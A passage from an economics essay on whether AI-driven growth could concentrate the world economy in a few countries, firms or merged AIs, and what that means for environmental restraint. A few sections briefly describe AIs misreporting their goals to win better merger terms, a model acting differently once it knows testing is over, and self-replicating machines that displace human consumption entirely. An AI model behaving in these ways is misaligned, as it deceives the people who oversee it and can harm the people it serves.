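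The environment may fare very differently depending on who leads. If the two actors start as equals, with c at 10% and growth following Davidson's equation, the unrestrained one reaches the 1% line for waste heat after about seven doublings. By then the restrained one holds 7% of output, compared with 38% under steady growth. But if the restrained actor starts with 60%, the unrestrained one never grows to four times its starting size. If it began with 40% of present energy use, it would level off at about 31 terawatts, far below the 1,220 terawatts at the 1% line.

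A restrained leader could therefore protect the climate without coercing anyone, provided that c is only 10%. For waste heat, c is probably that low only if the leader can put most of its industry in space. The protection would also be temporary, because the rival would keep growing after the leader hit its own limits and stopped accelerating. From 31 terawatts, the rival would need only about 5.3 more doublings to reach the line.

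### Trade, suppliers and precedent

Davidson's first objection to the simple picture is about trade. If countries trade freely, a country's growth depends on the size of its trading bloc. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

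Davidson thinks one country or company could outgrow the rest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If AI multiplied US output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would rise from a quarter to 72%. The same change would take China from 20% to two thirds. The comparison with Britain is loose, since its rise took four centuries and still left 92% of output elsewhere.

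By Davidson's figures, the US, the European Union, Japan, the UK, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output, so an alliance of them might not need to increase its share first. But under Davidson's equation, the alliance would need 12 doublings to reach 99%. It would also start only 1.02 times as large as the rest of the world, so if the rest formed an unrestrained bloc, any restraint cost above 2% would make the alliance lose.

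But if everyone keeps trading with everyone, no bloc outgrows the rest, because all actors share in the growth of one large economy. A restrained actor then falls behind only at the slow rate given by the steady-growth formula. Trade therefore delays consolidation, and it also delays the loss of restraint by keeping small handicaps from reinforcing themselves.

A leader that wants to cut off trade faces a second problem, because no country makes everything that growth requires. Chip production, for example, spans many countries, and without the Dutch equipment maker ASML the US would have to rediscover years of that company's work. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, in which case a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten to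 separate to win a trade deal that preserved its lead. Davidson suggests that a few weeks of slower growth may seem minor compared with lasting dominance.

But the losses probably wouldn't be equal. A leader with a 60% share would lose its whole advantage if the break shrank its output by a factor 1.5 times as large as its rivals'. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research showing that China is more exposed than the US to disruptions in the chip supply chain. So a Chinese lead might not survive a break in trade that an American lead would.

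Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Seven such rounds would leave two people, so a majority that foresees this may prefer never to start.

Davidson gives several reasons why the fear of a precedent might not deter anyone. A bloc might simply take the risk, as coup plotters do, or use AI to make binding promises never to split. Davidson finds two other reasons most convincing. A shared ideology may unite the first bloc but no faction within it, and a single country's government can stop parts of its own economy from breaking away. Limited energy might also weaken that fear, because a 51-to-49 split needs about 11 doublings to play out and Earth has room for only one such round, unless a second faction breaks away before the first round ends.

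### Copying the leader

Davidson has the most trouble answering the objection that new techniques spread from leaders to followers, which is called technological diffusion. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the US during their catch-up decades. In AI, Davidson says that merely announcing OpenAI's o1 model, with a graph of how its performance rose with more computing per answer, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Followers can also buy access to a model and train another on its outputs, or buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

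Companies in the leading country would help spread the technology because they want the sales. Davidson describes American AI systems telling workers in German factories how to build better robots. American firms would earn money from this, but the new robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run in order to increase its share of the future economy.

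Davidson thinks a country would probably need unusual internal coordination to outgrow the rest. A small group that had seized power might manage it, or a US-led bloc might extend its current chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Davidson thinks the leading country likely could outgrow the rest if it made a determined effort to block diffusion, but is unsure whether it would.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give a reason to expect poor countries to catch up less in future, even if ideas spread freely. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones on average for about 75 years because they had plenty of workers without good equipment, and imported machines made those workers much more productive. If robots can replace the workers, this advantage disappears, and each country's income per person stays roughly in proportion to the capital it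 started with. Valuable natural resources might help some countries, but they earn only about 5% of world income. The spread of ideas might therefore stop a leader from pulling further ahead without letting the followers close the gap.

Diffusion also slows a leader down less if copying doesn't speed up along with everything else. Suppose followers are four months behind in an economy that doubles every year. The leader is then a third of a doubling ahead, or about 1.26 times as large as an otherwise equal follower. If growth accelerates to a doubling every month and followers' AI systems speed up copying to match, the lag shrinks to ten days and the ratio stays at 1.26. But if people do the copying at human speed, the lag remains four months. The leader is then four doublings ahead and has 94% of the two economies' combined output.

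Millidge states a similar condition for AI systems that improve themselves. To pull away, a system must double its capability in much less time than its lead over its nearest rival. Training a successor takes three to six months today, so a developer a few months ahead can train perhaps one successor before the rival reaches the level where the developer started.

### How far behind the followers were in 2026

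Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, show how quickly AI capabilities spread. For each major open release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. Several flagship releases were two to six months behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. The best open model of late 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

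Open models' lag doesn't seem to be shrinking. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI put it at around three months on average in October 2025, and at an average of four months on its combined index of capabilities for the first months of 2026. Lags on particular skills can be longer. In September, open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about how to assemble furniture from photographs, a test of visual and spatial reasoning that may be more relevant to robots than a mathematics exam is. In October, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute had found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (August 2026).

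These lags may understate the leaders' advantage, because they only count models that the public can use. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A country that wanted to outgrow the rest could also stop releasing its best models, which would cut followers off from the outputs they learn from.

Falling costs also spread AI by making last year's best performance affordable to almost everyone. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. Using five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since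 2023. At that rate, the price of what the leader could already do falls by more than half during a four-month lag.

Low-cost AI reasoning helps a follower only if it has chips to run it on, and the gap in chips is much wider. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it stood at about 80,000 H100-equivalents (a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists one of China's largest sites at 81,000 in November 2026, about the record of 27 months earlier. The record has doubled nearly four times since then, so Horinger should have about 7% of the capacity of today's largest site. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028, a rise of about three quarters, while the record would more than quadruple if it kept its pace.

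China's domestic chip supply is also likely to remain far behind. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these forecasts imply that Nvidia's total output of computing power would still be roughly 100 times Huawei's in 2028, down from about 200 times in 2026. Smuggling makes up some of China's shortfall. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia, nearly half of what Horinger cost to build.

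The next table converts these gaps into doublings, as Davidson did with the 14 years. It compares two otherwise equal economies that follow the same path, one behind the other by the length of the gap. Treating a lag in software or chips as a lag in the whole economy is crude and probably exaggerates the lead.

| Gap | Length | Leader's share if economies double every year | Doubling time that would give the leader 99% |
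|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release | 64 days | 53% | 10 days |
| Average for the best open models, early 2026 | 4 months | 56% | 18 days |
| Open models in hacking, upper estimate | 7 months | 60% | 32 days |
| Horinger compared with the largest data centres | 27 months | 83% | 4 months |

Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI, in line with Binder's estimate from US industrial data, and thinks doubling within weeks might be possible at the limits of technology. At yearly doubling, the lags in software would be too short to let anyone outgrow the rest. The gap in computing power might be large enough if it carried over to factories and robots, because it would give the leader far more than the majority share that Davidson's argument requires.

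### One company with a trillion dollars

Davidson also asked whether a single company could outgrow the whole world, and judged it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by being the first to automate AI research, then using its lead to buy up most of the world's AI chips, win favourable regulation or even sabotage its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental labour, but would still need machines, mines and factories.

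World output is about $100 trillion a year, and productive physical capital is worth about four times as much, or $400 trillion. Even spending $1 trillion a year, which is more than the US government spends on physical capital, the company couldn't buy a majority of that. It would have to build capital that copies itself. Starting from $1 trillion, nine doublings give

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

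which is more than the rest of the world has. Davidson generously gives the company nine months to do this before a rival develops equally good AI, so its capital would have to double every month.

At the yearly doubling expected just after AGI, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months, so Davidson would bet against one company outgrowing the rest immediately. In a later note, Davidson says it is better to start from the period just after a "software intelligence explosion", a burst in which AI rapidly improves AI software, and finds the scenario more plausible on that basis. Accelerating growth would also make it easier. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, a company could outgrow the rest in nine months even if its first three doublings took about seven weeks each.

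A deadline like this leaves little room for environmental restraint. If the company gave up a tenth of its growth to limit pollution, it would double only 8.1 times in nine months and end with about $274 trillion, well short of half the world's capital. The most it could give up and still reach half is about 4%. A company that succeeded would therefore probably have been careless about the environment while it was growing, although it could change once it had won.

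A company could refuse sales that spread its technology more easily than a country could, because one management decides what to sell. But its government would have strong reasons to stop it, since a company with that much industry could turn its industry into military power. The company would have to lobby, fight competition lawsuits and make the government dependent on its services, all within the same few months.

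### Claims in space

A country could also gain ground by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Almost all of the Sun's energy misses Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would dwarf all others. Davidson asks whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 90% of this energy. It might succeed if the first to arrive can keep others out. It might also reduce resistance by credibly promising not to interfere with other countries on Earth. But if others see the danger and claim their own portions, the country may get only about 60% of the new resources.

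Even if countries claimed space resources only in proportion to their output, those claims could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output through better technology. Eventually it runs out of things to invent, the others catch up, and its lead disappears. If it claims 90% of the solar system before then, it can keep its lead even after the others match its technology.

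For restrained actors, when space is claimed could therefore matter as much as how it is divided. Suppose restrained and unrestrained actors start as equals with c at 10%, and everyone claims space in proportion to output at the end of Earth's 13 doublings. Under steady growth, restrained actors would hold about 29% of the space and could keep it, since they would then give up almost nothing by sparing Earth. If growth followed Davidson's equation without trade, they would hold about 0.1%. If everyone claimed space after only three doublings, restrained actors would hold 45% under steady growth and 37% under Davidson's equation.

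### The most patient owners

Trammell and Patel describe a slower kind of outgrowing, between owners of wealth within and across countries. Today, extra capital loses value when there are too few workers to use it, since a third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. This lowers the return on capital, raises wages and limits inequality. Once robots can do all the work, extra capital keeps its value, and capital's share of income approaches 100%, up from a historical 20 to 40% in developed countries.

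Wealth would then go to those who start out richest, save the most, commit their heirs to keep saving and invest for the highest long-run growth. Investing for long-run growth roughly means following the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and so balances growth against the risk of ruin. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investment opportunities, the probability that Kelly-like investors own at least 99% of the world's wealth, or any other share short of all of it, approaches 1 over time. New fortunes would stop replacing old ones, because the entrepreneurs would be AI systems that somebody already owned.

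The result concerns the very long run, and the erosion formula shows how long that could be. Suppose two investors start equally rich, and one reinvests 90% of its returns while the other reinvests 80%. The second grows 11% more slowly, as if it had a restraint cost of 11%, and its share of their joint wealth takes about 60 doublings to fall to 1%. Patience therefore concentrates ownership about as slowly as steady competition removes restraint. Patience can also cancel the cost of restraint. An owner that gives up a tenth of its growth for the environment but reinvests 90% of its returns still grows slightly faster than one that shows no restraint and reinvests 80%.

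Wealth would concentrate faster if richer investors earned higher returns. Trammell and Patel cite Thomas Piketty's finding that larger American university endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010. They also note that private firms, which small investors usually can't buy into, held 19% of US corporate capital by 2025, up from 8% in 2000. If the richest always had access to the best investments, their lead would help them pull further ahead, much as in Davidson's equation, though trade would not stop it.

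Trammell and his co-author added several notes in January 2026 in response to economists' comments. Tom Holden had argued that a government could even out after-tax incomes by taxing consumption and leaving capital untaxed. They agreed, but replied that this would slow growth in much the same way as taxing capital. A flat consumption tax with the revenue shared equally would also still let capital become completely concentrated, so limiting the concentration requires a tax that rises with wealth. In another note, Trammell considered whether a steady supply of new goods might slow or block the acceleration that standard theory predicts from capital-driven growth, but thought it unlikely to do so permanently.

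A reader raised a more basic objection, that AI systems will probably own the capital themselves. They would know better than people which new kinds of capital to buy during a rapid transition, and the human share could fall to almost nothing. The patient owners would then be AIs instead of people, but the arithmetic would stay the same. If ownership were concentrated among a few people, those owners would still need breathable air, unlike AI systems.

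Mobile capital could also undermine restraint long before ownership became concentrated. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor sends all new investment to the other country, that country will hold twice as much capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, but after only about a year at a 100% return. An environmental rule that costs as much as the tax could have the same effect. The country with the rule would fall from half of the capital to a third by the time the other country's stock had doubled once. If the rule only lowered the growth rate of the country's capital by 10%, the same fall would take ten doublings.

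Robot factories could also be built almost anywhere, including in international waters, in outer space or in places without skilled workers. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax could work only with strong international coordination. They say sanctions against tax havens work today because havens have small economies, but a country that attracted most of the world's capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

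## Mergers and the limits on the size of firms

Two of the ten industrial groups could merge by signing a contract, whereas a country or company needs a large lead and several doublings to outgrow the rest. Firms have always had a reason to merge, because a firm without competitors can charge more. Yet rich economies still contain millions of firms, so something must make very large ones expensive to run. If AI removes that obstacle, mergers could leave a few actors in charge within the roughly seven doublings that unrestrained industry needs to reach the 1% line for waste heat.

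### Why there is not one big firm

Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because using a market is costly, though prices could in principle direct everybody's work. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate each purchase, and guess what it will need in a year. An employer replaces many separate contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within limits.

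The costs of organising work inside a firm rise as the firm grows. Managers make more mistakes about where to use people and machines, especially when the work is varied or spread over many places. Some people would also rather run their own small business than a department of a large one, so large firms have to pay them more. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

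Later economists put more weight on the difficulty of making employees serve the owner. Workers may slack, and managers may hide bad news or enlarge their departments for prestige. Owners pay supervisors to prevent this, but the supervisors also need supervision. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs.

New technology can make firms larger or smaller. Coase noted that the telephone makes it easier both to run a distant branch and to deal with a distant supplier, so its effect depends on which cost it lowers more. Suppose the cost of organising one more transaction rises in proportion to a firm's size, and the economy has settled at ten equal firms. If AI cuts costs inside firms to a tenth and the cost of using the market only to a half, each firm can grow to five times its size before buying from outside becomes cheaper, which leaves two firms. If AI instead cuts costs inside firms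 to a half and the cost of using the market to a tenth, the economy settles at fifty firms.

### Copies of one AI

Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AI would remove most of the costs inside the firm. In a company whose workers were all AIs loyal to the chief executive, nobody would need to watch for shirking or office politics. Copies of a single AI would share the same values, so they could ask each other for information and expect an honest answer.

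Size has advantages that agency costs currently cancel out. One comes from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose one company makes all the robot parts, at a cost of 2 per robot, and another assembles all the robots at no extra cost. If the price of a robot is P, customers buy 10 − P robots. The parts maker does best by charging the assembler 6 per robot, and the assembler then does best by charging customers 8 and selling two robots. Together they earn 12. If they merged, the combined company would pay only the 2 it costs to make the parts, so it would charge customers 6, sell four robots and earn 16. Making twice as many robots would also produce about twice as much smoke, unless the owner cared about air pollution.

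Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, also think that the obstacles to unlimited firm growth apply to humans and not to AI. People can communicate only so fast, and most dislike work. The paper describes a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split up their capabilities. As AI makes it cheaper for one firm to hold many capabilities, and as different markets come to need similar ones, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across industries. If the real economy behaved like this, a long period without much consolidation would be poor evidence that none was coming.

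Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, modelled a headquarters and several local managers. As long as local knowledge stays in the managers' heads, they should own the assets they work with, because ownership gives them a reason to learn more. Once AI can record that knowledge and send it to headquarters, central ownership produces more if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

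where N is the number of sites, K is the number whose information headquarters can process, α is the fraction of a manager's productivity that survives without headquarters, and λ is the factor by which joint direction raises productivity. Take ten power stations, with α at 0.1. If headquarters can keep track of only two of them, joint direction must make effort about 5.6 times as productive. If it can keep track of all ten, a 12% gain is enough.

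Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local. No contract can cover every event, even between machines. Laws may also require a human to decide, and signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. Industry in space might therefore have more independent decision-makers than industry on the ground, although a distant mine can operate on its own for an hour and still follow its owner's pollution rules.

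In the comments under Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that even loyal AIs might have to devote a lot of resources to communication. At large companies, Shah had agreed with the plan but found it too big and complicated to understand. Dai replied that a company could run its divisions almost as separate firms, under a chief executive who steps in only when coordination would be worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting interests are probably the larger cost. Communication matters as well, since the teams of agents that Paliskara and colleagues tested on shared budgets did far worse when they couldn't message each other.

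Shah then asked what would replace competition as a test of each division. Dai answered that divisions can keep separate accounts, and the company can close those that lose money. This is the selection among departments that Patel described, and it would favour dirty divisions if the accounts left out smoke. Unlike in an open market, though, one chief executive can add a charge for smoke to every division's accounts at once.

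Shah also expected governments to keep blocking excessive mergers, but Dai thought that US law forbids mergers mainly when they reduce competition, so it may not stop monopolies in separate industries from merging. Dai also thought that countries restrain big companies partly because they are inefficient today. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* predicts that some countries will go further and put all their productive resources under one AI to out-compete the others. Shah answered that a less efficient country survives, so it doesn't have to copy its neighbours unless they threaten it militarily.

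The erosion formula supports Shah over short periods. If strict merger rules slowed a country's growth by a tenth, and it started level with a rival that had looser rules, it would still have a third of their combined output after the rival's output had doubled ten times. But the formula assumes that governments never change their minds. Dai pointed out that many Western intellectuals favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed to be doing well, so governments might imitate a successful rival long before it overtook them. Dai acknowledged that the same episode is also a reason to distrust theory on this subject, since the theory that planning would win was wrong.

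### Cheaper markets

AI can also do the work that makes using markets expensive. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, lists learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking compliance, all of which software agents could do for very little money. An agent can request hundreds of quotations at once and keep bargaining for months, because its time costs almost nothing. A robot maker might then buy its motors from that week's cheapest seller, without needing to own a motor factory.

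*The Headless Firm* (2026) makes a similar case and adds that knowledge now goes out of date so quickly that firms pay more to maintain a wide range of skills. It expects the effect to be uneven, because a company that has built everything around one supplier's records system can't easily leave. The supplier could exploit this, which is a traditional reason for bringing such work in-house.

AI companies may themselves lose business to their customers' agents. According to *Going Headless?* (2026), customers in fields such as law and accounting used to buy complete AI products because fitting the parts together themselves was too much trouble. Their agents can now do this, so customers will pay less for the parts of a product that agents can assemble cheaply.

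Agents seem less likely to remove the market costs that come from conflicting interests. A seller's agent has no reason to reveal the lowest price the seller would accept, and a buyer's agent has no reason to admit how badly the buyer needs the goods. Copies of one AI working for one owner can share this information. As ordinary paperwork becomes nearly free, this difference could decide where firms stop growing, and it favours large firms. Today's agents can already handle much of the paperwork, but a giant company staffed by perfectly loyal AIs is still hypothetical, so firms could shrink for a while before they grow.

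A fall in the size of firms would be bad for environmental restraint if it increased the number of independent actors, but it might not. Fifty small firms that all rented the same AI from one supplier might behave much like a single firm.

### Merging two sets of goals

AIs with different goals might combine more completely than companies can. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that two AIs could build a third one, give it a weighted average of their goals, and hand over all their information and property. If U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome serves each of the original AIs, the new one would maximise

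w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that they agree in advance. When two companies merge, they stop paying the costs of trading with each other but take on more employees who want different things. The new AI would have only one set of goals, so it would avoid both costs. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

Before giving up its property, each side would need to know that the new AI had the agreed goals, and that the other side had handed over everything and kept no hidden copy of itself. It would also want to know that the other side had described its goals honestly, since an AI could get a better deal by exaggerating how much it cared about something. Even if both sides were honest, an AI maximising the weighted sum of their goals might spend everything on one goal if it turned out to take far fewer resources to satisfy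 than the other.

Dai thought that checking a new AI during its construction would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI runs. This advantage mostly disappears if the AIs are neural networks. Engineers train a neural network rather than writing its goals directly, and the goals it ends up with are hard to read from its billions of parameters. Hadfield and Koh say that we cannot be sure what such systems are optimising. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then suggested that a user who had trouble with a spouse hire an assassin.

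Two AIs could therefore watch every step of the new AI's training and still not know what goals it had learned. Watching would make it harder for either of them to cheat, but both might lose if the new AI had goals that neither had intended. Testing it would help only if it behaved the same way once it knew the tests were over. Copies of the same model would have less to check, because they would already share whatever goals their training had produced.

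AIs that can rewrite themselves could merge without building a new AI. Each would adopt the combined goal, and a third party they both trusted would confirm the change. Dai noted that this method might stop short of a singleton, because once only two groups are left, nobody remains to act as the third party. Those two rivals might pollute more than several traders would, because they would fear each other.

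### How much selection comes first

A merged AI would protect the environment only if the AI that cared about the environment still had enough weight when it merged. Suppose a careful AI and a careless one both value industrial output, but only the careful one values clean air, which it considers worth 10 units of output. Keeping the air clean would reduce output by 2 units. To the merged AI, clean air is worth 10w units, where w is the careful AI's weight, so it keeps the air clean if w is more than a fifth.

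If weights match shares of the economy, the erosion formula gives a deadline for the merger. The table assumes that the careful side starts with half the economy and that restraint slows its growth by a tenth. The accelerating case uses Davidson's equation and assumes no trade.

| Value of clean air to the careful side, in units of output | Weight it needs | Latest merger, steady growth | Latest merger, accelerating growth |
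|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 20 doublings | 5 doublings |
| 200 | 1% | 66 doublings | 10 doublings |

Under steady growth, careless industry reaches the 1% threshold for waste heat after about seven doublings, well before careful AIs have lost their influence. If AIs learned to merge just before that point, they would still give substantial weight to protecting the air. Under accelerating growth, an AI that cared only moderately about the air would already have lost its influence by the time waste heat reached the threshold.

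The careless AI would also have to want the merger. If merging saved 5 units of output that the two AIs had been spending on haggling and guarding against each other, the careless AI would be better off even after the merged AI used 2 units to keep the air clean. If merging saved only 1 unit, the careless AI would do better to stay separate and pollute.

The careful side's values might not last until the merger, either, which is Assadi's worry about stopping competition late. Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme example from Ely and Szentes, who model machines that can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some mutant machines more than replace themselves, and nobody can reliably tell which ones they are. In every stable outcome the mutants take over, and human consumption falls to zero. If AIs descended from such machines merged, they would give no weight to people's need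 for air.

Merging also takes time. Ten groups that combined in pairs would need four rounds to become one (ten, five, three, two, one). If negotiation and checking took a year per round, the process would take four years. An economy that doubles annually would double four times in that period, which is within the limit for waste heat. An economy that doubles monthly would double 48 times, so the final merger would come far too late unless the checks sped up too.

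### How fast industries have concentrated

Computers moved decisions from branches to headquarters before modern AI. In the 1980s, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields used an expert system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

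Over the same period, businesses with a single shop fell from roughly half of American retail sales and employment in 1977 to a third in 2007, according to figures from Decker and colleagues cited by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. The five careful groups lose the same share over ten doublings of the economy when restraint slows their growth by a tenth. At 3% growth, those 30 years were only about 1.3 doublings, so independent shops lost share about eight times as fast as the careful groups would, as if being independent had slowed their growth by nearly 80%.

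The comparison covers only retail, where the lost sales went to many competing chains, but it suggests ordinary business advantages can change an industry much faster than a modest environmental cost does. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang (2023), in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, found that information technology (IT) helped larger firms more because it made them better at repeating their operations in new places and industries. They consider IT spending one of the main causes of rising concentration in the United States.

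Takeovers also played a part. Private-equity funds, which buy companies with investors' money, often have a company they own buy up smaller ones in the same trade. Such deals rose from 43% of all buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, and spread to ordinary businesses such as car washes.

Share prices give a longer record. In March 2026 the economist Hendrik Bessembinder extended an earlier study of American shares to cover 1926 to 2025. Over that century, an economy growing at 3% a year would double about 4.3 times. *The 4% Problem*, a newsletter article (Public Markets, 2026), reports the study's results. The study measures wealth creation, meaning shareholders' gains beyond the return on Treasury bills. About one firm in 600, or 46 in all, produced half of the $91 trillion total. The best 1,082 firms accounted for all of it, since the gains and losses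 of the rest cancelled out.

The earlier study stopped at 2016, when 89 firms accounted for half of the $42.6 trillion total. The number of firms behind half of all wealth creation nearly halved in nine years, while the economy grew by less than 0.4 of a doubling. If the number kept halving at that pace, it would fall to five after about 1.3 more doublings of the economy, long before waste heat became a problem.

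That projection probably overstates the speed of consolidation. Much of the recent change comes from high share prices at a few technology firms, which partly reflect hopes about future profits. Apple and Nvidia alone account for about a tenth of the century's total. Making its shareholders rich does not give a firm control over other firms, so the number of actors in the American economy has fallen much less than one might infer from these figures.

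Very fast growth also tended not to last. None of the 30 stocks with the highest annual returns is among the 30 with the highest lifetime returns. Those with the highest lifetime returns had a median return of only 13% a year, but had been listed for about 94 years on average. The six firms that created the most wealth lost an average of 80% of their value at some point, and Amazon took more than eight years to recover from its worst fall. A company trying to outgrow the world in a few months would not have time to recover from such a fall.

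### The AI industry in 2026

The AI industry's costs tend to favour a small number of firms. Shahidi and colleagues point out that training a leading model is a large one-off cost, while most of the cost of running agents depends on how much customers use them. Entry is also becoming more expensive as the largest data centres grow. Hadfield and Koh describe how agents produce data as they work, how the data improve the agents, and how a firm can copy each improvement to all its agents at once. A firm with more customers might therefore keep improving its agents faster than a firm with fewer.

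New competitors, such as Amazon with its Ergo model, are still arriving, so the number of organisations able to build a strong model does not seem to be falling.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish companies that build their own models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from those that adapt other companies' models, such as Harvey and Sierra. They leave open whether sellers of agents will have to build their own models to succeed. If sellers do have to, the market for agents will probably become as concentrated as the market for models. *Going Headless?* suggests less concentration among the specialist sellers, who may end up supplying parts to customers' own agents and facing more competition for each part.

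Governments could help AI companies consolidate the economy through takeovers. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but dangerous path on which governments, under pressure from geopolitical rivals, exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The exemptions give these companies an advantage in buying other businesses, and they absorb energy, logistics and much else into what Carvalho calls an "AI black hole", located mainly in the United States and China. Security agencies then become partners in running the companies. The exemptions could easily extend to environmental rules.

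Carvalho notes that the scenario depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leading companies. A software lead of a few months gives them little protection, and in late 2026 there was no clear trend towards fewer firms making models. Computing power is harder to copy than a model, so a company whose models were only briefly ahead could still own the data centres that its competitors had to rent.

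## Conquest, world government and treaties

A company that buys up its rivals still has to obey a government, unless it becomes strong enough to defeat one. Consolidation therefore also depends on how many governments there are. That number has fallen enormously over the past few thousand years but has risen since 1945.

### Five thousand years of states

In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a 2005 lecture, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about half a million independent political units around 1500 BC, most of them single villages. By 2005 it had 193 states. That is an average of one halving about every 310 years, and if that rate continued, the number would reach one around the year 4350.

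Carneiro thought war was the main cause of political consolidation, but only where the losers had nowhere to go. Villages in the Amazon basin fought often, but the losers moved away and cleared new fields, so the villages stayed independent. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in short river valleys with desert on both sides. Once the valleys were full, the losers had to stay and submit, and villages grew into chiefdoms and then states. AI actors that share one planet are in the same position as the Peruvian villages. If industry moves into space, the losers of a war may be able to leave, so conquest might consolidate the world more easily before then.

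Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, used an "effective number" of states, in which large states count for more than small ones. It is the same calculation that turns a Herfindahl index of 2,600 into 3.8 equal firms. Measured by land area, the effective number fell from close to a million 5,000 years ago to 24 in 1995. Measured by population, it fell from about a thousand to 15. The area figures fit a simple curve, where t is the year AD:

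effective number = 1,300 × e^(−0.0019t)

On this curve the number halves every 365 years and reaches one around the year 3800. On the population curve it halves about every 870 years and reaches one around 4300. Taagepera also reports earlier projections by Naroll, Marano and Carneiro. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) revises the dates.

| Projection | Date of a single world state | What it assumed |
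|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Even odds by 2200 | Some state would always be at least as large as the Soviet Union |
| Carneiro, 1978 | About 2300 | The number of units would keep falling, and faster than a constant rate implies |
| Marano, 1973 | About 3500 | The largest empire would grow exponentially until it filled all dry land |
| Taagepera, 1997 | About 3800 by area, 4300 by population | The effective number would keep falling by a constant percentage |
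| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | About 3700 by area, 5000 by population, 4600 combined | The 5,000-year trends would continue |

The earliest date rested on an assumption that failed within 25 years, when the Soviet Union broke up. The later dates have other weaknesses. Taagepera counted each patch of colour in historical atlases as a state, and treated the whole world as one system even when its parts had no contact. Many record-breaking empires also grew by claiming nearly uninhabited land, as Britain did with the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. No such land is left outside Antarctica, so a new record holder would have to take territory from other states.

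The population figures probably matter more for pollution, since sparsely populated land has few factories, and they show much less consolidation. The effective number by population was already down to about 5 around AD 100. It returned to about 5 after 1800 and had tripled by 1995.

These projections use calendar years. At 3% growth, the economy would double about 76 times by the year 3800, but energy use on Earth can double only 13 more times. Perhaps the number of states depends on economic growth instead, because richer societies can govern larger territories. Taagepera puts the world's population around 3200 BC at about 14 million. If each person produced $700 worth of goods a year in today's money, roughly subsistence, the world economy has since doubled about 13 times. The effective number of states by area halved about 15 times over the same period. At that rate, it would fall from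 24 to one within about four more doublings of the economy. The effective number by population would take about nine. A world state would then arrive at around the time waste heat reached 1% of absorbed sunlight.

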